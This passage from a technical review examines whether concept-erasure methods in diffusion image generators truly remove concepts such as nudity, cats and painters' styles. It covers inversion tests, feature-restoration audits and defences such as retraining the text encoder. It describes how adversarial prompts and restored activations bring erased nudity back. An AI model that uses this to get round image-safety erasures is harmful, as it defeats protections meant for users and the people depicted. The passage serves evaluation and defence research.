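The study relies on *inversion*, which means running the image generator approximately backwards, from a picture to a starting noise that would produce it. This is possible with a sampler that adds no randomness, because a given starting noise then always leads to the same picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted pictures of each erased concept, then ran the erased model forwards to see whether the picture came back. They reasoned that a model that no longer represented a concept should fail to reproduce the picture or should need a very unlikely starting noise.

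The erased models could still reconstruct the pictures. For nudity, reconstruction quality averaged about 34 decibels on a standard scale, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2% of the full brightness range. A detector found nudity in every reconstruction. *M-ErasureBench* (2026) reports a similar effect for everyday categories such as dogs and trucks. In one of its settings, erased models were given an empty prompt and noise made by inverting an image of the erased concept. They reproduced the concept more than half the time for nearly all categories.

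To measure how unusual the starting noise is, Rusanovsky and colleagues use its negative log likelihood,

$$-\log p(z)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_i^2,$$

where *k* is 16,384, the number of values in the latent. They calculate it for three sets of noise. One set comes from pictures of the erased concept (*E*), another from ordinary reference photographs (*R*), and the third is true random noise (*N*). The *relative distance* is

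$$d(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E,N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R,N)}.$$

Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work needed to reshape one distribution of likelihood values into another, as if each were a pile of earth. A relative distance of 1 means that the noise for the erased concept is as close to true noise as the noise for ordinary photographs is. A successful erasure should give a much higher value, such as the 43 in the paper's illustration. The largest value in the main test was 2.49, for ESD's erasure of parachutes.

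Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that information about erased concepts persists, but their scores for the unedited model complicate this conclusion. On parachutes, the unedited model scored 2.17 and ESD scored 2.49, so most of ESD's score reflects something about pictures of parachutes and not the erasure. On nudity, the unedited model scored 1.37 and ESD scored 1.45.

Low values can also mislead, because the relative distance is a ratio. After editing with EraseDiff, another erasure method, the noise for nude pictures was over five times as far from true noise as in the unedited model, but the noise for the ordinary photographs used as a reference was nearly fourteen times as far. The larger change in the reference photographs lowered the score for nudity to 0.54, which on its own looks like a complete failure to forget.

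Reconstruction quality doesn't help compare the methods either. For nudity, the eight erased models scored between 34.05 and 34.32 decibels, and the unedited model scored 34.21. For the tench, every model scored 31.41. These scores could mean that none of the methods removed anything, or that reconstruction doesn't require a representation of the concept.

### Does the test supply the answer?

The shared weakness of these tests is that a supplied image, or noise computed from it, may already contain the concept. The arithmetic of inversion shows how this can happen. One step of generation without added randomness has the form

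$$z_{t-1}=a_t z_t-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t),$$

where *a<sub>t</sub>* and *b<sub>t</sub>* are fixed numbers. Inversion solves this for the noisier latent:

$$z_t=\frac{z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta}{a_t}.$$

The same prediction *ε<sub>θ</sub>* appears in both equations with opposite effects. Suppose a latent has a single value of 2, *a* is 1.25 and *b* is 0.5. If the network predicts 0.4, inversion gives (2 + 0.2)/1.25 = 1.76, and generation returns 1.25 × 1.76 − 0.2 = 2. If the network predicts −3, which may be badly wrong, inversion gives 0.4 and generation again returns 2, so the reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

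In practice, the program doesn't yet have *z<sub>t</sub>* when it needs the prediction for it, so it approximates, and errors build up. But an accurate reconstruction mainly requires the network to make nearly the same predictions in both directions, which it can do even if the predictions are poor and it never learned what the picture shows.

The starting noise is also large enough to encode the whole picture, since it has the same number of values as the latent. *There and Back Again* (2024), a study of inversion, found that values in inverted noise are much more correlated with one another than values in true noise.

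The relative distance can't detect such patterns. The likelihood formula depends only on the sum of the squared values, so sorting the values of a random noise sample from smallest to largest wouldn't change its likelihood, even though the result would look nothing like noise.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the best evidence that a generator can reproduce a picture without any knowledge of its subject. In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, they took a generator trained only on dogs' faces and inverted pictures of human faces, churches and galaxies into noise. With its weights unchanged, the generator reconstructed all of them well from that noise. The noise does carry information about what a picture shows, since a linear classifier given only the noise could tell dogs from human faces with 97% accuracy and dogs from churches with 99%.

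When Zhu and colleagues added randomness to the generation process, a human face gradually became more like a dog. Without randomness, the starting noise determined the picture, but as randomness increased, the picture depended more on the generator's training. Their generators worked directly on pixels and took no prompts, so the result may not apply exactly to Stable Diffusion. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *TINA+* that even a network with random weights can produce a recognisable image of the target, so reconstruction alone doesn't show that a model has kept a concept.

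The problem is less serious for some older generators. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) used inversion on GANs, which produce a picture in a single pass. A GAN trained on bedrooms reconstructed outdoor scenes badly and turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed. What was missing from these reconstructions showed what the generator couldn't draw, but the same reasoning may not work for diffusion models.

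Rusanovsky and colleagues tested whether inversion is too powerful. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the shuffled picture in a model that had supposedly forgotten churches. The reconstruction scored only 15 decibels, compared with about 26 for the intact church, and the noise was less likely. Inversion therefore doesn't work equally well on every picture, but a shuffled picture is unlike almost any photograph, so the result may show only that the network reconstructs natural-looking pictures better. A photograph of something absent from the training data would be a better comparison, and the generator trained on dogs passed that test with churches.

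How much a test reveals about an erased model depends partly on how little of the image it supplies. Inversion supplies a complete picture in another form, and the masked pictures supply four fifths of one. Five borrowed steps supply only a rough beginning, so UCE's 42.7% in that test is more informative than the results of the other two, or than its own 62.1% after ten steps. The noise test supplies no image, although using CLIP to choose among 24 attempts favours the concept. The published version of Lu and colleagues' study added a test in which a separate classifier steers the picture towards the concept. This recovered traces even from models that had resisted other tests, but the classifier had learned to recognise the concept and could have contributed some of what appeared.

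### A model that never learned the concept

The most useful control would be a model trained in the same way as the original, but without any pictures of the concept. Running the same tests on it would show how often the concept appears when there is no knowledge to recover. One could then express an erased model's result as the share of the original ability that remains:

$$\text{share remaining}=\frac{\text{erased}-\text{control}}{\text{original}-\text{control}}.$$

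With five borrowed steps, UCE scored 42.7% and the original model 78.0%. The published figures are compatible with a control score of either 5% or 40%. At 5%, the share would be 37.7/73, or 52%, and we could reasonably say UCE had left about half of the ability in place. At 40%, the share would be 2.7/38, or 7%, and UCE would have removed nearly everything the test could detect.

No study of erased text-to-image models seems to have made this comparison. The generator trained on dogs comes closest, but it was never part of an erasure experiment. The comparison would be expensive for a model as large as Stable Diffusion. Filtering the training data is also difficult, because removing every image with "cat" in its caption would leave the cats in photographs captioned "my living room". Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on filtered data, but it is an imperfect control for nudity because it still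 draws some nudes and has a different text encoder.

Small models, like those that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, would avoid most of these difficulties. A researcher could train one model on every combination of shape and colour and then erase blue circles from it, train a second model without any blue circles, and test whether each can finish a blue circle that the first model began before the erasure.

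The control might succeed, since models can sometimes combine familiar properties in new ways. If a model trained without nudes could complete one from a rough start, knowledge of skin, bodies and poses would be enough, and an erased model's success would no longer be evidence that it had kept a representation of nudity. If the control failed where the erased model succeeded, the erased model must have kept something specific to the concept.

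## Putting the original model's features back into an erased model

Half-finished pictures and inverted noise both give the erased model an image, which may already contain the concept. SAE-Audit, the method in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), supplies only a direction from the original model's activations, which it adds to the erased model's activations while that model generates an image. The erased model's weights and the prompt stay the same. If adding the direction for "cat" makes a cat appear, some layers of the erased model can still turn that direction into a cat.

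### How the audit works

The study covers 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4: four everyday objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters and logos, and nudity. It tests six erasure methods (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, and the newer SPEED and SDErasure), for a total of 78 concept-method pairs.

Each prompt has a counterpart that differs only in the concept. For "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk", it is the same phrase with "dog". Shi and colleagues used five kinds of scene for each concept: three to build the direction, one to choose its strength and one for the final test. They kept only cases in which the original model drew the concept when asked and the erased model did not. In 21% of cases the erased model still drew it, so there was nothing to restore. This left too few usable cases for 11 pairs, seven of them with SPEED, and the audit covers the other 67. The results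 therefore describe erasures that mostly worked on prompts naming the concept.

The next step is to train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations alone and use it to compare the two models feature by feature. Let *μ<sub>i</sub>* be the average difference in feature *i* between cat and dog prompts in the original model, and *s<sub>i</sub>* the standard deviation of that difference. Let *R<sub>i</sub>* be the fraction of the difference that remains in the erased model, limited to between 0 and 1. The feature's score is

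$$V_i=\frac{|\mu_i|}{s_i}\,(1-R_i).$$

Suppose one feature has an average difference of 4 in the original model, a standard deviation of 2, and a difference of 0.4 after erasure. Its score is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. A second feature has a difference of 3, a standard deviation of 1, and a difference of 2.7 after erasure, so its score is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The second feature separates cats from dogs more reliably, but the first scores higher because erasure weakened it much more.

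The program selects a few dozen top-scoring features and adds their dictionary vectors *d<sub>i</sub>* to the erased model's activations, in the proportions found in the original model:

$$h'=h+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\mu_i\,d_i .$$

*S* is the set of selected features and *α* is the strength. (The full formula also rescales each channel.) Each affected layer receives the same vector at every position and step, in every scene. For comparison, Shi and colleagues built a random direction by giving the same values to other features. They count a concept as recovered if the share of pictures showing it is at least 20 percentage points higher with the direction built from *S* than with the random one, and a statistical test also supports the difference.

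They had two rules for choosing the layers and ran the whole audit under each. The first rule compares the concept's average effect on a layer with how much that effect varies between cases. The second compares the average effect with the overall size of the activations.

### What came back

| | Pairs audited | Recovered, first rule | Recovered, second rule | Recovered, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
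| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted content | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 |

Under at least one rule, 26 of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity met the criterion, compared with 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content. The total of 40 is a lenient count because every pair had two chances on the same test scenes. The second rule's count of 37 is fairer, although Shi and colleagues did most of those runs after seeing the first rule's results on the same scenes. They call all of these results exploratory.

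For nudity, the next table gives the percentage of test pictures in which NudeNet detected it. The original model's rate was about 90%.

| | Test pictures | First rule | Random direction | Second rule | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 17 | 47 | 6 | 71 | 6 |
| ESD-u | 25 | 8 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| UCE | 22 | 55 | 0 | 59 | 5 |
| SPEED | 19 | 42 | 0 | 74 | 0 |
| MACE | 26 | 35 | 0 | 77 | 0 |

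SDErasure is missing because it too often failed to erase nudity. With about 20 pictures per method, a ten-point gap between two methods amounts to about two pictures. Under the second rule, though, the gap between the chosen direction and the random one is much larger than ten points.

ESD-u is the most informative row because the method changed the U-Net layers outside cross-attention. The other five methods changed only cross-attention in these models, so we would expect their remaining layers to respond to the original model's activations much as before. Under the first rule, none of ESD-u's 13 concepts came back, but under the second, five did, including nudity. Some of the response therefore survives even when erasure has altered the layers that produce it.

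### New scenes, human raters and a newer model

Shi and colleagues repeated the cat audit for UCE on six new kinds of scene. The original files were no longer available, so they rebuilt the erased model and the dictionary from public weights. They fixed the direction and its strength before making any new pictures, and kept all 48 cases instead of only those in which the original model had drawn a cat. The detector found a cat in 7 of the 48 pictures with the direction, and in none with the random direction or with no intervention. The difference of about 15 percentage points is below the 20 their own criterion requires.

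In the main study, the same pair had a recovery rate of 76%. Keeping every case explains part of the drop, since even the original model's pictures passed the detector in only 21 of the 48 new cases. But 7 is still only a third of 21, well below 76%, so the earlier figure seems to have depended on the particular scenes or copy of the erased model.

People judged the results more favourably. Three raters looked at 80 pictures from the test in which UCE had erased cats, 20 from each condition. By majority vote, 12 of the 20 pictures made with the direction showed a recognisable cat, compared with 2 of 20 for the random direction. The raters also checked whether the rest of the scene and its arrangement matched the prompt. Ten of the 20 pictures made with the direction passed on all counts, compared with 1 of 20 for the random direction and 16 of 20 for the original model. This is the best evidence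 that the audit can restore cats in sensible scenes, though it covers only one concept and one method. The raters recognised a cat in 18 of the original model's 20 pictures, so the detector may have been too strict in the test on new scenes.

The third test used FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of the transformer FLUX, with English springer spaniels erased. The detector found the breed in 26 of 48 pictures from the original model, 6 from the erased model, 8 with the random direction and 11 with the chosen one. Its average score rose from 0.06 to 0.11 with the random direction and to 0.14 with the chosen one, so the random direction alone produced more than half of that rise. Perhaps any sufficiently large disturbance partly undoes this erasure. This was a pilot with briefly trained dictionaries, and it gives little reason to assume that the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 extend to transformers.

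### Fur without a cat

Most of the main results rely on detectors, which can respond to part of an object or to its texture. In some failed attempts to restore a cat, fur filled the frame, or an eye and a nose appeared at the edge of an otherwise empty scene. The detector gave such pictures a probability of 0.1 to 0.2 of showing a cat, which was too low to count as a success but far above the score for the erased model's own pictures.

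Other partial results did count. Under the second rule, the detector found bicycles in every test picture for all five methods audited. But only 1% of those pictures included the person the prompts also asked for, compared with at least 99% of the pictures from the original and erased models. Repeated bicycle frames had covered the scene and displaced the person.

In all five cases where a style was recovered, it was Seurat's. Shi and colleagues rescored two of these cases after adding "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's labels. The share of pictures recognised as Seurat fell from 94% to 19% for the model erased with ESD-x and from 78% to 22% for the one erased with UCE, while the share for the original model's pictures fell by at most 13 points. Putting the features back therefore mainly restored a surface of coloured dots.

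These failures make sense because SAE-Audit adds the same vector to the sky, the pavement and the place where a cat should sit. The vector doesn't indicate where the animal's head or body should go. That placement depends on the rest of the erased model's computation, and sometimes the model produces only the texture.

Shi and colleagues also used CLIP to check whether each restored picture still resembled the erased model's version of the scene. Of the 40 recovered pairs, 31 passed, including all five Seurat pairs, so the check can detect a lost scene but not a wrong identity.

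### Other directions

A random direction is a weak control because it may not resemble anything the network normally produces, so Shi and colleagues tried several other controls. The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which the detectors found the concept, under the second rule.

| Direction added | Objects | Nudity | Styles | Copyrighted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit's features | 68 | 66 | 24 | 17 |
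| Features chosen by SAeUron's score | 62 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Average difference over all activations | 20 | 18 | 37 | 4 |
| Linear probe | 7 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Another concept's features | 4 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Random features | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A direction built the same way for another concept had almost no effect, so the result depends on the direction's content, not just on its size or origin. But for nudity, the other concept was usually "cat", and a direction for swimwear or bare shoulders would be a harder test.

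The linear probe learned to distinguish prompts with the concept from prompts without it. Adding its direction restored the concept in only 5% of pictures overall, compared with 40% for SAE-Audit's features. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be nearly useless for producing it.

It is less clear which features to choose. Under the first rule, features that erasure had weakened restored the concept in 22% of pictures, compared with 4% for features it had left intact. This suggests that what survives in the erased model's response to the name is not enough to make the picture. But choosing features by SAeUron's score, which doesn't use the erased model, worked almost as well on objects. On the 48 new cat cases, with directions of equal size, it restored 21 cats, compared with 8 for SAE-Audit's own selection. So one can restore a concept without knowing what the erasure weakened,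 and a failed audit may only mean that the program chose the wrong features. Other interventions that used more information about the target also recovered concepts that the audit had not found.

### Why styles came back less often

The low rate for styles doesn't mean that erasure works better on them. Adding the average difference over all activations met a similar recovery criterion for 9 of the 14 pairs involving Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, while SAE-Audit's features recovered none of them. The gap was largest for Monet after ESD-u, where the rate was 88% with the average difference and 0% with the features. The layers could evidently still respond to these styles, at least enough to produce the brushwork, though the pictures often lost their composition.

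A plausible explanation is that a painter's style in this model is spread over more features than SAE-Audit selects. SAeUron needed only one feature per style, but its model was fine-tuned on 50 distinct styles. For objects and nudity, by contrast, a few dozen features did far better than the full difference, perhaps because they capture the concept and leave out much that is irrelevant.

The style detectors were also harder to pass. Even the original model's pictures passed only 47% of the time for Monet and 68% for Van Gogh, compared with 100% for every object. With copyrighted characters, the problem seems to be arrangement and colour. Pikachu's ears and cheek marks appeared on a white animal that the erased model drew in his place, but his yellow coat did not. The average difference did even worse on such content, so using a larger set of features did not help.

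SAE-Audit's results resemble those of EMMA, in which long descriptions usually produced everyday objects but seldom painters' styles. Perhaps concepts that many different wordings can produce have compact internal patterns, while styles that depend on a name do not. This is only a guess, because EMMA and SAE-Audit differ so much in their concepts and detectors.

Even a successful recovery of a style wouldn't show that the erased model had remembered it, because a model can imitate painters it has never seen if it receives enough information. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained a text-to-image model on photographs, after filtering out nearly all paintings and drawings. They then fitted a small adapter to between 9 and 50 works by each of 17 artists. When people compared how well pictures matched an artist's style, they preferred this model's pictures to those of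 Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, 76% of the time. The adapter changes the model's weights and contains far more information than one direction, so the experiment doesn't show that SAE-Audit could create a style from nothing.

### What the erased model contributes

The same problem occurs with cats. Adding an early version of the cat direction to a model that ESD-x had edited to forget cats produced cats even when the prompt asked for a dog. The detector found a cat in 29 of 40 such pictures, compared with 3 for the random direction and 2 with no intervention. Only 20 of the 40 still showed a dog. With truck prompts, cats appeared in 5 of 40 pictures. So the direction itself supplies the information that there should be a cat.

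A vector that is identical for every scene and position can't contain a picture of a cat, so the erased model's layers that receive it have to supply the shape, the pose and the fit with the surroundings. The audit shows that they can often do this, but it doesn't show how much information about cats the model retained without the vector.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, explain why the dog prompts matter. They trained a small network to report which features were present in its input, then trained it to stop reporting one of them, B. Restoring a single number in the output layer let the network detect B in 36% of the inputs that contained it, with false alarms on only 1% of the others. Another change also raised the output for B, but the output was higher when B was absent, so only the first change recovered the ability to detect B. By this standard, SAE-Audit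 has not restored the erased model's understanding of the word "cat", because the direction also produces cats when the prompt asks for dogs.

When Samanta and colleagues let training change the internal representation as well as the output, restoring that number no longer worked. This may be why the audit recovered fewer concepts after ESD-u than after UCE or ESD-x, although Samanta and colleagues studied a network far simpler than an image generator.

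SAE-Audit's direction could also work in a way that the network never uses on its own, like the toy bottleneck vector for running. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when one changes activations along a single direction. Suppose a network has two internal numbers. The first is 2 for cats and 0 for dogs, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output, but is always 0. Replacing a dog's component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with a cat's adds 1 to both numbers. The second number now changes the output, although it never differed between cats and dogs. In a language-model example cited by *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), changing activations along such a direction reduced the measured difference between two answers by 47%, while replacing the layer's whole output did not reduce it at all.

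SAE-Audit is less exposed to this problem than a vector trained to produce a concept, because its direction comes from differences that occur naturally in the original model. Shi and colleagues also copied the original model's complete activations into the same layers. This restored cats in 89% of pictures after ESD-x and 92% after UCE, while the direction alone restored them in 53% and 76%. We would expect this smaller effect if the direction were part of the signal that the network normally uses.

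The intervention also pushed few activations beyond their usual range. About 0.4% of the values fell outside the range that covers nearly all of the erased model's own activations, roughly twice the rate without the intervention. In the suppression experiments by Cassano and colleagues, the share outside the original range was between 19% and 84%, depending on the autoencoder. But *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking values one at a time can miss abnormal combinations. For example, if the normal states fill a circle of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

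*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing control, a model that never learned the concept. Jang and colleagues restored the original model's features for an unlearned class in image classifiers. One of their models started from a general pretrained network and learned a ten-class task without any of that task's bird pictures. It recognised none of the birds, but with the original features restored it labelled 96% to nearly 100% of them correctly, depending on the layer. They conclude that features for birds had survived from pretraining. That may be true, but the output for "bird" had presumably never been trained on a bird, so its reliable response is surprising. The restored features may have ruled out the other nine classes, leaving "bird" as the only answer. Restoration doesn't always succeed, since a method that resets layers scored 0%, but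 reset layers may simply be unable to use the original model's features.

For an image generator, this control would require two models that branch from a shared starting point that had not yet learned the concept. A model trained separately without cats would arrange its activations differently, so a direction from the original model would be meaningless in it.

The selected features respond less to "cat" after erasure, but this could be because the erased model is drawing something else. To check, Shi and colleagues gave the original model and the model with cats erased by UCE the same half-finished pictures. At each of three layers, the typical selected feature kept only 3% to 13% of its original response. However, only 8 of the 30 features would have been selected if the program had used these matched pictures from the start. For cats and UCE at least, erasure weakened the response to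 the name, but later layers could still use the pattern when the researchers supplied it.

Every prompt the audit uses for a target concept names it, so the audit can't show whether descriptions without the name rely on the same features. In EMMA, such descriptions still produced many of the erased objects. If they also reactivated the weakened features, that would be good evidence of a shared pattern that erasure had disconnected only from the name. If the objects appeared while the features stayed inactive, the descriptions would have to work in some other way. The prompts for this experiment already exist in EMMA, which shares three authors with SAE-Audit.

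## Defences aimed at phrases, at images and at internal features

Descriptions, borrowed latents and restored features can all bring an erased concept back. Developers have responded by changing the target they give the erasure program. Some supply many phrases instead of one keyword, or retrain the text encoder so that it stops passing the concept on. Others define the concept with pictures. Some safeguards instead leave the weights unchanged and correct the network's activations while it generates an image.

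### More phrases for the same concept

Pham and colleagues add context to the keyword. To erase cats, their method, Diversified Unlearning, would train on prompts such as "a cat on a windowsill" as well as "a cat", and would pair each one with an anchor in the same context, such as "an animal on a windowsill". For methods that train the network's predictions, the loss becomes

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{k\in C}\,\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,k+c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,k+c_a)\big\rVert^2,$$

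where *k* is a context from a list *C*, *c* is the keyword, *c<sub>a</sub>* is the anchor and *θ\** stands for the frozen original weights. A language model wrote the contexts, and Pham and colleagues kept only prompts that reliably produced the concept, usually 20 of them.

The shared context also protects other pictures, because the two prompts differ only in the thing the developer wants to erase. In one experiment, Pham and colleagues used AP to erase ten celebrities at once, and a vision-language model rated how closely pictures resembled the people named in the prompts. Adding contexts to the keywords lowered the average rating for the erased celebrities from 13.6 to 6.1 out of 100. It raised the average for 15 other celebrities, whom the model should still draw, from 15.0 to 51.2.

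UCE needs a different version. It edits matrices without looking at any pictures, and erasing whole prompts would also erase the contexts, such as "waving". Pham and colleagues therefore change only the embeddings at the keyword's own tokens, by mixing in a little of other phrases:

$$\tilde e_i=\alpha\,e_i+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\in C}e_i^{(k)},\qquad \alpha=0.999.$$

A mixture of 99.9% keyword and 0.1% other phrases is almost the same as the keyword. This version also adds the other phrases to UCE's preserve list, which may explain much of any difference it makes. Resemblance to the ten erased celebrities fell from 4.5 to 2.8, but resemblance to the 15 others also fell, from 31.4 to 24.4. When the target was Mario, the edited model drew him slightly better than before.

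The next table gives the number of NudeNet detections in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. The unedited model's images had 743 detections, or 362 excluding armpits, bellies and feet. ACE is a newer erasure method.

| | All exposed parts, keyword | All exposed parts, diversified | Without armpits, bellies and feet, keyword | Without armpits, bellies and feet, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
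| ESD | 377 | 212 | 178 | 98 |
| AP | 355 | 172 | 177 | 80 |
| UCE | 253 | 196 | 100 | 100 |
| ACE | 39 | 49 | 24 | 30 |

Diversified prompts roughly halved the detections for ESD and AP. For UCE, the whole improvement came from fewer detections of armpits, bellies and feet, and ACE did slightly worse. So the extra prompts most helped the methods whose keyword versions still produced a lot of nudity.

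### Why a longer list is still a list

A longer list still covers only part of the language. Consider again a single layer that turns text vectors into visual ones, and suppose that the training phrases have vectors *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>n</sub>*, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The smallest edit that gives every phrase its new output is

$$W'=W+\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,t_i^{T},$$

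where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the change that phrase *i* needs. As in the earlier toy example, the edit changes any other phrase only as far as it overlaps with these. In this simplified model, 20 phrases alter at most 20 directions, and the text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers each. Phrases that all contain the same name, as the Mario prompts did, are similar to one another, so they may add few new directions.

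TICoE, the method of *Beyond Text Prompts*, also trains on points between the phrases. At each training step it draws random weights and mixes the embeddings *e<sub>i</sub>* of all the phrases in its list:

$$e=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Mixing the phrases would add nothing for a single linear layer, because an edit that sends every phrase to the anchor's output also sends every mixture there. It can help in TICoE because TICoE trains the U-Net, which isn't linear. Without the mixing, one family of adversarial prompts brought back an erased object 38% of the time, compared with 2% for the full method. But a mixture always stays within the region that the phrases enclose, and the examples given for "church" all contain that word.

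Adding phrases didn't steadily improve the result either. The same adversarial prompts succeeded 26% of the time with 10 phrases in the list, 12% with 20, 20% with 40 and 22% with 50. *Beyond Text Prompts* concludes that about 30 phrases are enough to represent a concept completely, because the average similarity between the mixtures and the concept's own embedding stops rising around there. Average similarity is a poor measure of coverage, since a list that just repeated the keyword would score highest.

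### Retraining the text encoder

Edits to the cross-attention matrices have another limit, which a longer list can't remove. Suppose that "whiskers" and "purring" have the vectors *t<sub>w</sub>* and *t<sub>p</sub>*, and that a description containing both reaches the layer as *t<sub>w</sub>* + *t<sub>p</sub>*, which makes the network draw a cat. A developer who wants to keep both words has to leave their outputs unchanged, but then

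$$W'(t_w+t_p)=W't_w+W't_p=Wt_w+Wt_p,$$

and the description still produces a cat. The text encoder is not linear, and it processes the words of a prompt together. Retraining it can therefore give the combination a new embedding while each word keeps its old one.

Farashah and colleagues do this in TEA, which trains the text encoder and leaves the rest of the model as it was. A language model wrote 50 prompts containing nudity and five anchors for each, which describe the same scene with the person clothed. A small extra network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of embedding apart, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The encoder's loss is

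$$L=\lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{pres}}L_{\text{pres}},$$

where *L*<sub>adv</sub> is large as long as the discriminator can still recognise the concept, and *L*<sub>pres</sub> measures how far the anchors' embeddings have turned away from their original directions. Training takes five seconds.

Farashah and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the concept can still appear. Let *R<sub>c</sub>* be the probability that a prompt for the concept produces it, and *R<sub>a</sub>* the same probability for an anchor. Then

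$$R_c\le R_a+\tfrac12\,d,$$

where *d* is twice the largest difference, over a class of classifiers, between the share of concept embeddings and the share of anchor embeddings that a classifier accepts. If the best classifier accepts 60% of the first kind and 50% of the second, *d* is 0.2, and concept prompts can produce the concept at most 10 percentage points more often than anchors do.

The proof needs a class of classifiers that can pick out exactly the embeddings from which the generator draws the concept. The linear classifier that Farashah and colleagues used to check the trained encoder is weaker, so the fact that it struggles to separate the two kinds doesn't guarantee a small *d*. The bound also applies only to prompts from the same distribution as those that defined the concept, so in principle TEA has the same coverage problem as a list of phrases.

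TEA generalised well. On I2P, it reduced detections of exposed body parts by more than 99%, to 8. It removed male nudity about as thoroughly as female nudity, even though most of the training prompts described women. On three sets of adversarial prompts, it reduced the average rate of nudity from 93% to 1%, while UCE reduced it to 43% and ESD to 33%. Ordinary pictures matched their captions slightly less well, with the CLIP score falling from 31.45 to 30.72.

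TEA succeeds partly because it changes the embeddings at every position in the prompt. When Farashah and colleagues applied the adversarial loss only to the words that expressed nudity, the rate on one adversarial set rose from 1% to 28%, because the encoder had already spread the meaning of those words to other positions.

A retrained encoder also works with any generator that uses it. Farashah and colleagues put the encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX without further training. NudeNet's average detection rate on the adversarial sets fell from 66% to 25%. Many of the remaining detections seemed to be false alarms on clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether pictures are safe, flagged 16% of pictures in the worst set and less than 1% in the other two.

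The I2P result is consistent with implicit and explicit prompts having already converged in the text encoder, since training on explicit prompts carried over to implicit ones. But the prompt reaches the denoising network only through the encoder, so a thorough enough change to the encoder would stop implicit prompts no matter where in the model the concept was represented. TEA also leaves the denoising network able to draw the concept. If someone supplies a half-finished picture or a starting image that shows the concept, the network may still complete the image from a harmless prompt.

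### Pictures as the definition of a concept

Words may be a poor way to define a concept as broad as violence, which can mean blood, a gunfight or a riot. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, define such concepts by comparing pictures. For each of 400 prompts that contain the concept, they write a version without it and generate four pictures from each version. CLIP's image encoder turns every picture into a vector, and the program subtracts each vector for a picture without the concept from each vector for a picture with it:

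$$d=E_I(x)-E_I(x^-).$$

This gives 16 differences per prompt and 6,400 for the concept. A clustering program sorts them into 16 groups, and the average of each group is a *prototype*, which should represent one visual form of the concept.

Stable Diffusion can't take an image vector as its prompt, so the next step moves each prototype into text space. The program searches for a sequence of artificial token embeddings, *p*, that CLIP's text encoder turns into a vector pointing in the same direction as the prototype. When a user enters a prompt *c*, the program finds the most similar prototype and, if the similarity is above a threshold, steers the picture away from it:

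$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)-\beta\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big).$$

This is the arithmetic of Safe Latent Diffusion, with a learned prompt in place of a list of unwanted words.

On I2P, the share of flagged pictures fell from 35.6% to 5.2%, compared with 12.2% for ESD. For violence, it fell from 40.1% to 5.8%. The drop for sexual content, from 54.5% to 1.7%, is harder to interpret because the paper describes the detector both as Q16 alone and as Q16 combined with NudeNet, and Q16 alone misses most nudes. Still, the method does well on I2P, where most prompts seem to be implicit.

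Although pictures define the concept, the safeguard works entirely through text. It compares the prompt with the prototypes to determine whether to act, and it acts by subtracting a prediction that depends on artificial text. If the prompt were "a living room" and the starting image contained a cat, a prototype for cats would probably never be used.

TICoE generates 200 images of the concept, adds noise to them, and passes them through a small transformer that combines features at several scales. It then trains the U-Net on the result with ESD's reversed guidance, using a mixture of phrases as the prompt. *Beyond Text Prompts* reports that hardly any detections of exposed body parts remained on I2P. Every training step still uses a prompt about the concept, so the loss does not directly change how the network handles a picture of the concept when the prompt is empty or unrelated.

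*VisualErase* does train that behaviour. Its developers take pictures that show the concept and edit each one to remove it while keeping the rest of the scene. For nudity, an image-editing model adds clothes to 109 pictures. For Van Gogh, another procedure makes realistic versions of 100 pictures in his style. Let *z*<sup>src</sup> be the latent of the original picture and *z*<sup>ref</sup> the latent of the edited one. The program adds noise to the original,

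$$z_t=\alpha_t z^{\text{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon,$$

and trains the network to predict the noise that would make the edited picture the correct answer:

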